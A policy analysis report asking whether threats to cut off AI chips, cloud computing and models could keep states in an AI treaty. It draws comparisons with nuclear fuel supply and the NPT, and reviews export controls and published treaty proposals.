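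The cost of replacing its nuclear electricity gives some idea of how much South Korea would fear losing its fuel supplies. If gas-fired power stations with an efficiency of 50 per cent replaced all of it, they would need about 1.3 billion units of gas a year (traders price liquefied gas in units of one million BTU). At $12 a unit, this would cost roughly $15 billion a year, or about 0.8 per cent of South Korea's 2024 GDP. At $20, it would cost about $26 billion. With a year's fuel in stock, however, the reactors would close gradually, so the gas for the first two and a half years would cost only about $12 billion in total at the lower price.

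These figures leave out the cost of any new power stations and the damage from blackouts if South Korea could not build them in time. Even so, they are far higher than estimates of what the 1998 sanctions cost India. South Korea's nuclear exports would also suffer. Its state-owned nuclear company signed a contract in 2025 to build two reactors in the Czech Republic, and a customer in the European Union would find it hard to keep working with a state that had just left the NPT.

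South Korea might find another supplier. Russia is one of the world's largest sellers of enriched uranium and has interpreted the suppliers' rules loosely before. But Russia signed a defence treaty with North Korea in 2024, and China would have strong reasons to oppose a new nuclear-armed state nearby. Either might also demand political concessions that South Korea would not want to make.

South Korea is rich and could afford $15 billion a year for extra gas if it believed its survival was at stake. It would have more trouble replacing the American alliance or its access to American customers, who bought about $128 billion of its goods in 2024. Losing an eighth of those sales would cost its exporters as much revenue as the extra gas would cost its power companies. The nuclear cut-off would probably be one of the smaller penalties South Korea had to consider. The United States also has less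 control over South Korea's nuclear supply than in 1975, when South Korea needed American credit and an American company to build its reactors.

Burr thought South Korea would leave the treaty only in extraordinary circumstances, such as Japan acquiring nuclear weapons or the collapse of American security commitments. If those commitments collapsed, South Korea would no longer have an alliance to lose, and the fuel supply would be a larger part of any leverage the United States still had.

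## Which parts of AI supply could be cut off from a state that leaves a treaty?

Suppliers could end rented computing and online access to AI models within a day, because they keep the machines and sell only their use. Cutting off sales of AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run large models, would work much more slowly. A state that has bought accelerators can keep using them for years, but it falls behind while others buy newer ones. Suppliers cannot take back published model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone can keep a copy.

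| Input | Main suppliers | Does it run out? | Can the supplier take it back or switch it off? | When does the state feel a cut-off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor fuel | Russia, France and a few others | Yes, a reactor needs more about every 18 months | Fresh fuel could go back, spent fuel hardly ever | At the first refuelling after stocks run out |
| Reactors | Russia, China, France, South Korea, the United States | No, they last for decades | No | When parts or specialists run short |
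| AI accelerators | Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, with TSMC making nearly all | Not for years | They could go back by air if the buyer agreed | Gradually, as others add newer chips |
| Chip-making machines | ASML for the most advanced kind | No, but they need parts and servicing | Reportedly, for some of ASML's machines | Months for servicing, years for new machines |
| Rented computing | Mostly American cloud companies | Yes, hour by hour | Yes | At once |
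| Models over the internet | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others | Yes, query by query | Yes | At once |
| Published model weights | Chinese developers, with some American ones behind them | No | No | Only as newer models overtake them |

### Chips that keep working

By late 2025 Nvidia had sold about half of all AI accelerators, and its chips provided more than 66 per cent of the computing capacity in use, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), a primer by the research group Epoch AI. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the chips for most designers. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits beside the processor, comes mostly from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Together, the governments of the United States, Taiwan and South Korea could therefore stop most new supply.

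Supplier states could not easily stop the use of chips they had already let through. Goedecke argues in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* that accelerators probably last longer than that under heavy use. Goedecke traced the common claim of a three-year maximum to an anonymous comment and found better evidence in the records of Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. In its best-cooled section, more than 95 per cent of the processors survived for three years, an annual loss of under 2 per cent. Newer chips draw more power and may fail more often.

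Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* cites a Meta study for a much higher failure rate of 9 per cent a year. The figure seems to come from a 54-day training run on about 16,000 accelerators. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, lists 148 interruptions in that run from faulty processors and 72 from faults in their memory. That pace would mean about 1,490 interruptions a year, or roughly 9 for every 100 chips. Engineers can often restart or repair the hardware after an interruption, so 9 per cent is probably too high for permanent losses in normal times.

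A state under a cut-off would also lose the manufacturer's repairs. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures, cites IBM's experience that 2 to 5 per cent of hardware failed each month and that many of the failures needed the vendor to fix them. If a state could repair nothing, it would lose 22 per cent of its hardware in a year at the lower rate and 46 per cent at the higher one. Its engineers would surely manage some repairs, but ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* notes that Nvidia would not service large clusters of smuggled chips, and that it is unclear how well other engineers can do the work.

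Accelerators lose their commercial value quickly. According to figures cited by Fortune (2026), Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip, earned $36,000 in its second year and lost more than $4,400 in its fourth. The chip still works by then, but newer ones do far more with the same electricity. That matters to a company that can buy the newer chips, but a state that can't buy them will keep its old ones running because the alternative is having none.

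Because chips lose value quickly, a right to take them back would be cheaper to use than the same right over nuclear fuel. Suppose a supplier had sold 100,000 accelerators at $40,000 each and had to pay fair market value for their return, as the United States would have to pay India. Taking them back would cost $4 billion at first. If chips lose 85 to 90 per cent of their value within three to four years, as an analyst told Gulf News, the cost would fall to between $400 million and $600 million over that time. Chips also don't need shielded casks, though the buyer could still refuse to hand them over.

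### The arithmetic of falling behind

Suppose a state leaves a treaty with 100,000 accelerators, and the leading countries have a million of the same kind. After a year, 9 per cent of the state's chips have failed, leaving it with 91,000. The leaders' computing has grown 2.6-fold, which is how much the world's AI computing capacity grew in a year according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The state's computing has therefore fallen from 10 per cent of the leaders' to 3.5 per cent.

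If a fraction f of the state's chips fails each year and the leaders' computing power grows by a factor of g each year, then after t years the state's computing power relative to the leaders' is ((1 − f)/g)^t times what it was when supply stopped.

| Growth in the leaders' computing | Annual failures | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6-fold (world capacity, latest year) | 9% | 35% | 12% | 4% |
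| 3-fold (world stock in 2025) | 9% | 30% | 9% | 3% |
| 4-fold (OpenAI in 2024 and 2025) | 9% | 23% | 5% | 1% |
| 2.6-fold | 2% (close to Titan's record) | 38% | 14% | 5% |
| 2.6-fold | 22% (IBM's lower rate, no repairs) | 30% | 9% | 3% |

The two higher growth rates come from Epoch AI, which measures computing in "H100-equivalents", the number of H100 chips that could do as many operations per second. Epoch AI also found that the record capacity of a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. This is growth of about 3.3-fold a year, which falls between the two higher rates.

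The growth rate matters far more than the failure rate. Even if no chips failed, the one-year figure in the first row would rise only from 35 to 38 per cent. The penalty therefore depends on rapid growth in AI computing, which may not last. Epoch AI found that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023, with weak signs of a further slowdown. If the leaders' computing grew by only 50 per cent a year, the state would still have 61 per cent of its relative position after one year.

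South Korea's reactors, with a year's fuel in stock, would all have stopped 30 months after fuel deliveries ended. By contrast, in the first row of the table, three-quarters of a state's accelerators still work after three years, although its relative position in computing halves in about eight months. Hospitals and companies that used the accelerators would notice little, but a military or laboratory trying to match the leaders' models would notice quite soon.

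The chips could even become more useful in absolute terms. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. Some of that drop comes from newer hardware, which the state could not buy, but some comes from better models and software that would run on its old chips. The formula leaves out these improvements because it measures only the state's share of computing.

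The state's chips would not become obsolete at once either. According to Epoch AI's primer, leading chip designs since 2017 stayed in use for frontier models for a median of 3.9 years after release. A state that left with current chips would have chips good enough for frontier models for some years, but too few of them.

### Could a supplier make chips stop?

An expiring licence would make an accelerator more like reactor fuel. The chip would run only while it had a valid digital licence, which the supplier or a regulator would renew every few months. If a state left the treaty, the renewals would stop, and its chips would stop working once their licences ran out. If licences lasted three months and renewals ended when the state gave notice of withdrawal, the last chips would stop at about the end of a three-month notice period like the one in Article X.

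James Petrie, a researcher on AI governance, published a design for such a licence in 2024. Chipmakers would add it by updating the chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it. Petrie thought that Nvidia's H100 probably already had the security features the design needed. But the design is only a proposal, and Nvidia has opposed the general idea, saying in August 2025 that its chips do not and should not have kill switches.

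Expiring licences would also change what a supplier's government has to do, because a cut-off would become the default for chips the buyer already has. Section 128 of the US Atomic Energy Act already makes a cut-off the default for new nuclear exports, but no nuclear supplier can do the same with a reactor it has delivered. The licence would work only on chips that had it when the state left the treaty, since a departing government would be unlikely to install it afterwards. That government would possess the chips and have strong reasons to defeat the mechanism, so engineers would have to design it to withstand a state's efforts to do so.

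Location checks are closer to practical use. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software for data-centre operators that can indicate where a chip is running. The usual method times the chip's reply to a message from a server at a known place. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than about 1,000 kilometres away along the cable. Other delays make the chip look farther away than it is, so the check gives only a maximum distance.

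A location check would be more useful against new chips arriving through third countries than for chips a state had bought openly, since the supplier would already know where those were. Epoch AI's primer estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of China's computing. ChinaTalk's estimate is lower, at about 450,000. A location check does not switch a chip off, but if suppliers combined it with renewable licences, a chip found in the wrong country could be refused its next licence.

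### Machines that make chips

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. A factory that already has one can keep producing without buying another, so a ban on new machines would take years to have much effect. Cutting off parts and maintenance would have an effect sooner, because the machines are complex and depend heavily on ASML's engineers. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could also remotely disable its EUV machines in Taiwan if China invaded. If so, ASML can shut down machines it has already sold, which suppliers of chips and reactors cannot do.

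Denying chipmaking machines would affect few states, since few have factories that make advanced chips. China does, and export controls have kept EUV machines out. It still makes AI accelerators, but the controls have made each one weaker. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre with its best mass-production process, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects China to have no equivalent to the EUV machines until after 2030, and expects the gap in density to stay at about twofold through 2030 as both companies improve.

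### Rented computing and online models

If a state that leaves the treaty rents its computing, the owner of the chips can close its account. The state has nothing to return, because the chips are in someone else's data centre. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held around 71 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Large users rent too. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* reports that OpenAI mostly rents, on long-term contracts.

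Losing access to foreign data centres could be a large loss even for a state with many chips of its own. ChinaTalk estimates that China had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including about 1 million through data centres abroad. The second figure is very uncertain and could be anywhere from 600,000 to 1.8 million. On the central estimates, a complete cut-off would remove more than a third of China's computing at once, about as much as two years of chip failures at the highest rate in the table above.

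Many of those data centres are in Southeast Asia, and Chinese companies built some of them. Suppliers would need help from both the host country and the owner to cut them off. Suppliers would be in a worse position if the data centre were in the departing state. A foreign owner could block remote access, but the government could seize the building, as the Arms Control Association fears Saudi Arabia might do with an American-run enrichment plant.

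Access to models over the internet is the easiest part of AI supply to cut off. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run their best models in data centres they control or rent, and customers use the models without receiving the weights. If a company blocks the state's users, software that depends on its model stops working the same day. Users can usually switch that software to another model, so the damage depends on how good the best remaining model is.

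### Can China supply what others withhold?

China makes more accelerators than any other state outside the American-led supply chain. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer, will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million chips. The gap in computing power is much wider, because Huawei's best chip does only about half as many operations per second as Nvidia's H100. Huawei's output would equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's about 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

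Some of that output depends on foreign HBM. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of it before American controls took effect in December 2024, much as a state might fill its fuel stores before leaving the NPT. The stockpile was enough for one to two million Ascend chips, and Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026. HBM is therefore the AI input most like nuclear fuel, since the cut-off began to hurt when the stockpile ran down. If Huawei had only Chinese-made HBM, its output could stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

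A state that makes its own chips loses relative position more slowly. If its factories add chips equal to a fraction h of its starting stock in the first year, it ends the year with (1 − f + h)/g of its original position. Suppose China lost its rented computing and had 1.8 million H100-equivalents left. Adding Huawei's 880,000 would make h about 0.49. With 9 per cent failures (f = 0.09) and 2.6-fold growth elsewhere (g = 2.6), China would keep 54 per cent of its position, compared with 35 per cent if it made nothing. Without the foreign memory, Huawei's output would be nearer 500,000 and China would keep about 46 per cent. Other Chinese companies would raise these figures somewhat. ChinaTalk counts Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and Hygon among those that have sold more than 100,000 chips each.

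These comparisons rest on published specifications and probably overstate Huawei's performance, because its software is less mature than Nvidia's. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but the run failed and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's new data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. Huawei is strongest at connecting thousands of weaker chips into one system, though it has not published the figures needed to judge how well that works.

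A state other than China could ask Huawei for chips. The company is exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, and its next accelerator goes on sale in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). But Huawei cannot yet meet demand at home, so it would have few chips to spare for a large customer. It could more easily supply a small state, since 50,000 Ascend chips, about 3 per cent of its output in 2026, would provide the computing power of some 25,000 to 30,000 H100s.

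An American decision to resume selling AI chips to China would do more to undo a cut-off than Chinese factories could for several years. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that 3 million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. France similarly undid much of the American cut-off at Tarapur by supplying fuel. For AI chips, the United States is for now both the country most likely to impose a cut-off and the supplier most able to undo it.

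### Open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. A state cut off from OpenAI or Anthropic can run one of these models on its own chips without asking the developer. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a single disk. Copies spread to many countries within hours of release, and no one can recall them. Deleting the original would not affect those copies, just as Canada's withdrawal did not affect the reactor design that India had already copied.

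In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far users of these models lag behind users of closed ones. For each open-weight model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched its score on an index of several tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, compared with 368 for the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2. Another closed model had reached 337 about 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

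Other measures give a somewhat longer delay. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its own index, and its *Data Insights* puts the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. All these figures compare models that the public can use, so they understate the gap with models the leading companies have not released. Even so, a delay of three to seven months is a mild penalty for most users. It would matter most where a short lead is decisive, as it might be in finding and fixing software flaws before attackers find them.

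A state that has downloaded an open-weight model still needs AI chips to run it for millions of people, and many more to train a successor. Suppliers that withheld chips would therefore limit how much the state could use the model.

The short delay also depends on developers continuing to publish model weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the delay grew by a day each day for the next 29 days because no open-weight model overtook it. If all developers stopped publishing weights on the day a state left the treaty, and the state could not train a better model itself, a three-month delay would grow to about fifteen months after a year.

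## Who has proposed or already uses conditions on AI supply?

Researchers have proposed several agreements that would give member states AI chips or models and deny them to outsiders, but no government appears to export on these terms. The United States attaches many conditions to sales of its chips, and China has proposed export controls. These conditions serve the exporting government's policy. A state cannot secure its supply by joining a treaty and would not automatically lose it by leaving one.

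Nobody appears to have published a proposal for Section 123 agreements on AI by that name either, although some of the schemes below would work similarly.

### Five proposals

Most of the ideas date from 2022 to 2024. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, used a mathematical model to study when a leading state could keep a rival out of a dangerous technology race by sharing other discoveries with it. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an organisation that would certify how well whole countries regulate AI. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposed a club led by the United States and its democratic allies, named after President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech.

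Two proposals from 2025 go further. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggested a "Secure Chips Agreement" as the counterpart of the NPT. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a complete treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The institute argues that AI far more capable than humans would probably kill everyone if developers built it with today's methods.

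| Proposal | Who is inside | What members receive | What outsiders are denied | What happens to a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stafford and Trager | A leading state and one rival | For the rival, a steady share of the leader's discoveries | Later discoveries | No exit clause; if either side breaks the deal, sharing ends for good and the race resumes |
| Trager and colleagues | Any state whose regulation passes review | Open trade in chips and AI products with other certified states | Chips, and markets for goods made with their AI | The summary has no exit clause; without a certificate, a state would face the same restrictions as outsiders |
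| O'Keefe | The United States, its democratic allies and most states willing to follow the rules | Options such as subsidised models, computing and cash | Chips, large amounts of cloud computing and the weights of risky models | No exit clause; a state that breaks the rules risks expulsion and a cut-off |
| Belfield | States with certified regulation of advanced AI | The right to import advanced chips | Advanced chips | The summary has no exit clause; a state without certification could not import |
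| Scher and colleagues | All states that join, under a council of the United States and China | New chips, and the use of existing AI under inspection | AI chips and chip-making machines | Twelve months' notice, during which its large groups of chips must leave the country or stop working for good |

### Why a leader would keep sharing

In Stafford and Trager's model, two states build up AI knowledge. The first to pass an unknown threshold gains a lasting advantage, and research by either state can cause accidents that harm both. A discovery is worth α in each period to a state that holds it alone, or α/2 to each state if both hold it. Sharing one discovery therefore reduces the leader's payoff by α/2 per period and raises the rival's by the same amount. The leader may accept this loss because the rival does no research in return, so it can neither win the race nor cause accidents.

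Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it shares an older one with the rival, which keeps the gap between the two states constant. If the leader stops sharing or the rival starts researching, the deal ends permanently. The rival keeps everything it has already received, because the model gives the leader no right to demand it back.

Sharing knowledge keeps the rival close enough to threaten a new race, so the leader has a continuing reason to share. Ongoing payments to stay out would be simpler, but the leader would have no reason to keep paying once the rival could no longer catch up. The rival would foresee this and refuse the deal. A single large payment would also fail, because the rival could take the money and race anyway.

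The size of the gap can therefore decide whether a deal is possible. In one of the model's examples, both states keep to the deal when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the lead is one discovery, the rival prefers to race, and if the lead is three or more, the leader prefers to stop sharing.

The model fits the United States and China better than it fits the United States and a small buyer of chips. A state with no hope of overtaking the leader has little to bargain with, unless the leader fears that the state's research might cause accidents. Such a state would depend on the leader's goodwill or on rules that bind the suppliers.

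### Rules that bind the suppliers

The Nuclear Suppliers Group cannot force a member to stop selling, so Russia was able to stretch its rules to supply India, and China did the same for Pakistan. Trager and colleagues suggest a way to avoid this with AI. A state would be certified only if it wrote the trade restrictions on uncertified states into its own law. A supplier that kept selling chips to an uncertified state could then lose its own certificate. Governments usually have to act together to punish a state, but these restrictions would apply unless governments agreed to waive them.

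This improves on the nuclear suppliers' rule, but it would be hard to use against the largest suppliers. If the United States failed its review, other members would have to restrict trade with the country that designs most of their AI chips, so they would probably find a reason to renew its certificate. A legislature can also repeal restrictions that its own exporters dislike, as Congress began to do within two months of the 1998 nuclear tests.

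The scheme would also hurt a state that makes its own chips, because members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries. China could use Huawei's chips in place of some American ones, but it could not easily find other buyers for its exports. However, a customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer used an AI model to design a pump. Because so many companies now use AI, a strict ban might also cover most of a country's exports, and importers would press their governments to relax it.

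The certificate would cover only civilian AI. A state could keep its certificate and its supply of chips while its armed forces developed dangerous systems. The NPT, by contrast, forbids non-nuclear-weapon states from making nuclear weapons.

Belfield's agreement is closer to the existing nuclear rule. A state would need certified regulation to import advanced chips, much as it needs full-scope safeguards to buy a reactor under the suppliers' guidelines. If the certificate lapsed when a state left the agreement, its imports would stop without anyone having to find it at fault.

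### What a departing state could keep

O'Keefe warned that badly designed help could let a state abandon the agreement and "still walk away with shared assets" such as chips and model weights. Of the forms of help he lists, the supplier can cut off a subsidised model used over the internet or computing in someone else's data centre. But the state would keep any cash and training it had received, and it could keep a locally adapted model if it held the weights.

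He did not say how a state might leave lawfully. But his export controls apply to non-members, so a state that left would presumably lose access to new chips whether or not it had broken a rule. He also conceded that the scheme would be much weaker if China built an independent chip industry and did not join.

Only Scher and colleagues wrote an exit clause. Article XV of their draft borrows the NPT's "extraordinary events" test and adds terms that the NPT lacks:

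1. The state gives 12 months' notice, where the NPT requires three.
2. During those months, it helps the treaty's technical body confirm that it will be unable to build or run dangerous AI after it leaves.
3. It must move its large groups of chips and its chip-making machines "from its territory to Executive Council-approved control or render them permanently inoperable".
4. After it leaves, other states may still take "protective actions" against it if they have credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence. These actions include sabotage and military strikes.

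A large group is any set of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, and Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach that limit. At the same efficiency, 100,000 H100s would take less than three hours. The draft targets the chips a state already has because a state that lost all future supply but kept 100,000 H100s could exceed the treaty's main limit on the day it left.

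The clause goes further than the American return right over nuclear exports. It covers chips the state made as well as those it imported, and it does not mention compensation, whereas the United States would have to pay India fair market value. A state would accept these terms when it joined, so they would not change its right to leave afterwards.

But the state could refuse to hand over the chips, as North Korea refused to release the machinery used to build its reactors. Scher and colleagues accept that sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons programme, and their draft ultimately relies on the threat of force. They mention other options, including switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips, licences that several members would have to keep renewing, and data centres in third countries.

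A departure by the United States or China would be especially hard to handle. The two countries are the only initial members of the Executive Council, which makes new decisions only by consensus. If China gave notice of withdrawal, it would apparently remain on the council for another year and could veto any plan for where its own chips should go.

Some of the draft's rules would limit the damage from a withdrawal before any state gave notice. Members could normally buy chips from one another, but the council would have to unanimously approve each sale of chip-making machines, partly based on the risk that the buyer might withdraw. The nuclear suppliers similarly apply stricter rules to enrichment plants than to fuel. The council could also cap chip production so that a state could not build up a large stock and then leave.

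Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

### The American rule that nearly covered the world

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of AI chips. In 2024 it created a scheme that let approved data centres abroad receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), the host government had to assure the United States that the technology would be "safe and secure". This is probably the closest the United States has come to a Section 123 agreement for AI, because it combined a promise from the buyer's government with approval of particular sites. But the promise was about protecting American technology and did not limit the host country's own AI.

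In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration tried to set worldwide conditions on AI supply through BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule sorted countries into tiers for chip exports. Broadly, close allies faced few limits, most other countries could buy limited quantities, and countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, remained largely shut out. The rule also controlled exports of the unpublished weights of some advanced models. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, one aim was to give the most advanced chips and models to destinations that would accept certain safety and security measures.

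Exporters did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025. The Trump administration dropped it shortly before then, after industry and American allies protested, so the largest attempt so far to attach conditions to AI supply was never really tested. Because the United States had written the rule alone, it needed no one's consent to abandon it.

### Deals with the Gulf states

The administration instead sought deals with individual governments. In May 2025, it announced a technology framework with the United Arab Emirates. The framework included a one-gigawatt data centre, the first part of a planned five-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi, according to Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025). An H100 chip uses about 700 watts, so one gigawatt could power up to 1.4 million of them if cooling and other equipment used none of it. The world's largest AI data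 centre at the time reportedly had about 200,000, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

*U.S. AI Statecraft*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that the Emirati deal and a similar one with Saudi Arabia serve several American aims: tying the Gulf's digital infrastructure to American rather than Chinese technology, opening markets for American chips and cloud services, and bringing Gulf investment into American AI. A Gulf government that turned to Chinese suppliers would undermine the first aim, and might put its American supply at risk, without doing anything an AI safety treaty would forbid.

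AI cooperation has also become part of wider American diplomacy in the region. *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026), an opinion essay in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, says that Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led framework within 48 hours of each other in January 2026, and credits AI with achieving what decades of diplomacy could not. Trump has similarly linked the Saudi nuclear agreement to recognition of Israel.

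### Selling chips to China

In January 2026, the United States began to allow some sales of advanced chips to China, the country its controls had mainly aimed to restrict. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms. According to the text in the Federal Register, they include the following:

- Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States for use there. If American customers bought a million, Chinese customers could buy up to 500,000.
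- Production for China may not take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
- The buyer must screen its customers and stop unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely.

Trump also imposed a 25 per cent import tariff on these chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The Washington research institute CNAS (2026) explains that together these measures work as a 25 per cent fee on exporting the chips to China.

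The first two conditions protect American customers, and the fee raises money for the US government. Only the screening rule deals with who uses the chips. None of these terms requires China to regulate its AI developers, admit inspectors or limit what it trains. A treaty that tied supply to such commitments would have to replace these terms or compete with them.

### Following Chinese companies abroad

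The United States then tightened its control over Chinese companies in other countries. In May 2026, BIS (2026) confirmed that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The requirement dates from November 2023 and applies wherever the company operates, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. An exporter therefore needs a licence to supply these chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, even though Malaysia is under no embargo.

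Companies could still get round the controls by renting chips in third countries, so BIS (2026) issued a rule in November to stop this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips since 19 November if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies based in China or the other listed countries.

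The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure American export rules use for chips. An H100 scores 15,824, so a data centre reaches the threshold when it provides such companies with the equivalent of about 760 H100s. Operators cannot avoid it by spreading the work across several sites that run as a single system.

The requirement also applies if an owner buys chips for other customers and later decides to serve Chinese ones. American consent rights over nuclear material also continue to apply after delivery. Data centres that already served such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Lawyers at Morrison Foerster think some of the rule's claims about whether earlier arrangements were legal could be challenged.

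The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS sees a risk that companies there will divert them. Buyers with American headquarters can qualify for an exemption. A Malaysian data centre could lose its supply because of who its customers are, and a Malaysian company could face delays that a nearby American competitor avoids. Malaysia could not prevent either outcome by joining an AI treaty and complying fully with it.

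The rule also restored licence requirements for three groups of countries, which have long included Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Exporters therefore probably still need permission to ship under the two countries' chip deals, as they do under a Section 123 agreement.

### China's draft controls

China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026, including some models, AI agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese company would need permission to install a restricted model on computers abroad, but foreign users could still reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft exempts technology that developers have already made public and offers a simpler licensing procedure for open-source exports. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology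 would remain freely exportable and that one purpose of the controls was to prevent misuse.

Until the final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of technologies on the draft list in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

These controls matter to any state that hopes to replace American models with Chinese ones. It could still run the open-weight models it had already downloaded, and the exemption for public technology suggests that China does not want to stop their spread. But to run a restricted model on its own computers, the state would need approval from the Chinese government, which could refuse a treaty member in good standing or supply a state that had just left.

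## Would the threat of a cut-off hold states in an AI treaty?

The threat would probably keep a state in the treaty if the state bought or rented nearly all its AI computing and membership gave it a dependable supply. The threat would be weaker against a state that makes some of its own chips, and it would do little to keep the United States or China from leaving. No such treaty exists, so the evidence comes from American export controls and the nuclear record.

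### The case for the threat

Belfield makes the fullest case for such a penalty in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making advanced AI chips each depend on a single company. Those companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a few friendly governments could enforce the penalty. They could also leave most of the chip trade alone, because the best AI chips make up less than 1 per cent of all high-end chips. Stockpiling wouldn't protect a buyer for long, because newer chips soon outperform the stored ones.

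Recent events suggest that a cut-off can hurt quickly. In mid-November 2026 the United States announced its rule against renting large amounts of advanced computing to Chinese companies abroad. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back*, describe what happened over the next ten days:

- Tencent's president told investors that the company might need longer to develop a future AI model. He said this on 18 November, a day before the rule took effect.
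- Alibaba's chief executive said that it might scale back its long-term plans for data centres.
- Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre that was going to serve ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.
- At least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to customers in South-East Asia.

One American think tank had expected the foreign computing available to Chinese companies to nearly triple during 2027. But the United States did not offer China a set of commitments that would have kept the supply open. The companies' reactions are good evidence that a cut-off does harm, but we can't tell from them whether a government would change its policy to avoid one.

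A penalty can deter a state from leaving only if the state considers it before giving notice. Suppose a government would gain 10 units of value by leaving and lose 30 if suppliers cut it off. It is 80 per cent sure that they would cut it off if it left, and it fully trusts them to keep supplying it if it stays. The expected loss from a cut-off is 24, which exceeds the gain of 10, so it stays.

Suppose the government also sees a 50 per cent chance that suppliers will cut it off while it is still a member, perhaps over an unrelated quarrel. Leaving then raises its risk by only 30 percentage points, so the expected cost of leaving falls to 9 and the government leaves. In general, the threat works when (p − q) × C is greater than G, where p is the chance of a cut-off after leaving, q is the chance of one while staying, C is the cost of losing supply and G is the gain from leaving. Suppliers can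 strengthen the threat by punishing departures more reliably or by supplying loyal members more reliably.

### The main suppliers could leave too

No obvious supplier could threaten the United States or China with a cut-off. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a treaty signed by China and the members of NATO in which neither side has the technical means to switch off the other's chips. It concludes that "only minor material factors" would bind the great powers, and that they would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

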